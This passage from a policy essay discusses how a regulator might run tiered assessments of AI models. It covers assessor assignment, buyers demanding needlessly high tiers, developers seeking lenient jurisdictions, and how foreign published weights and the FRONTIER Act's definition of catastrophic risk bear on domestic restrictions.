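A regulator could combine the two approaches. Developers would choose their own assessors for tiers where mistakes are visible and correctable, and the regulator would assign assessors for dangerous hosted models and published weights. Few models would need assigned assessors, so most of the market would stay open to competition.

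### When buyers demand the top tier for everything

The opposite of tier-shopping is requiring a higher tier than the agency needs. An official may get the blame for a breach but rarely for an excessive requirement, so asking for Class D may be the safest career choice even when the agency only wants to host public guidance. Small providers that can't afford Class D would then lose the contract, and the agency would pay for evidence it doesn't need.

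If the same thing happened with AI, assessors would have less time for the most dangerous deployments. Suppose a team has 60 weeks to assess 12 deployments, only two of which are dangerous. If the ten ordinary ones get two weeks each, the two dangerous ones can have 20 weeks each. If all 12 must meet the top tier, each gets five weeks.

Developers might also seek a higher tier than they need, because a top-tier certificate is good advertising and the highest tier feels safer when the fine for claiming too low a tier is very large. A regulator could discourage this by publishing examples of what each tier is enough for and requiring public buyers to explain in writing why they need a higher one. It could also protect officials who followed those examples from blame if something went wrong.

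### Models released in other countries

A cloud provider that wants a government's contracts has to meet that government's rules, but an AI developer may have more freedom to go elsewhere. Even within the EU, a single scheme can give countries different roles. CISPE points out that any member state could recognize a cloud provider under the proposed sovereignty levels, but only the state with the provider's European headquarters could enforce the decision. If the final law kept this arrangement, a provider might seek recognition from an accommodating government and put its European headquarters in another country that rarely enforces the rules.

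Governments can limit this by applying their rules to any company that sells hosted access in their territory, wherever it is based. They have much less control over weights that a company publishes in a country without a permission scheme. A regulator could still stop large cloud companies from offering such a model and bar public agencies from using it, but neither measure would stop a small group from running it on its own computers.

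Developers could then argue that a strict tier at home is pointless, since anyone can get similar help from a foreign model. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model). A developer apparently couldn't use that exclusion just because a foreign model gives the same answer. This isn't completely settled, because another part of the definition refers to help with weapons "that is not publicly available" and does not specify whether help from another model counts as publicly available.

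The argument is also weaker if the foreign model arrives later. If a developer limits a model that finds software flaws to a small group, and a foreign company publishes a similar one six months later, the restriction has given defenders six months to repair their systems. The delay would do less against biological misuse, because immune systems can't be patched like software, though governments could use the time to improve screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines. If the weights of an equally capable model are already public, keeping a hosted model from ordinary users may prevent little harm while denying it to people who need it for defense.

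The regulator should therefore review its tiers when a foreign model appears, but it should test the model first. A foreign developer can exaggerate what its model does, and domestic companies that want looser rules would have an incentive to repeat the claim.
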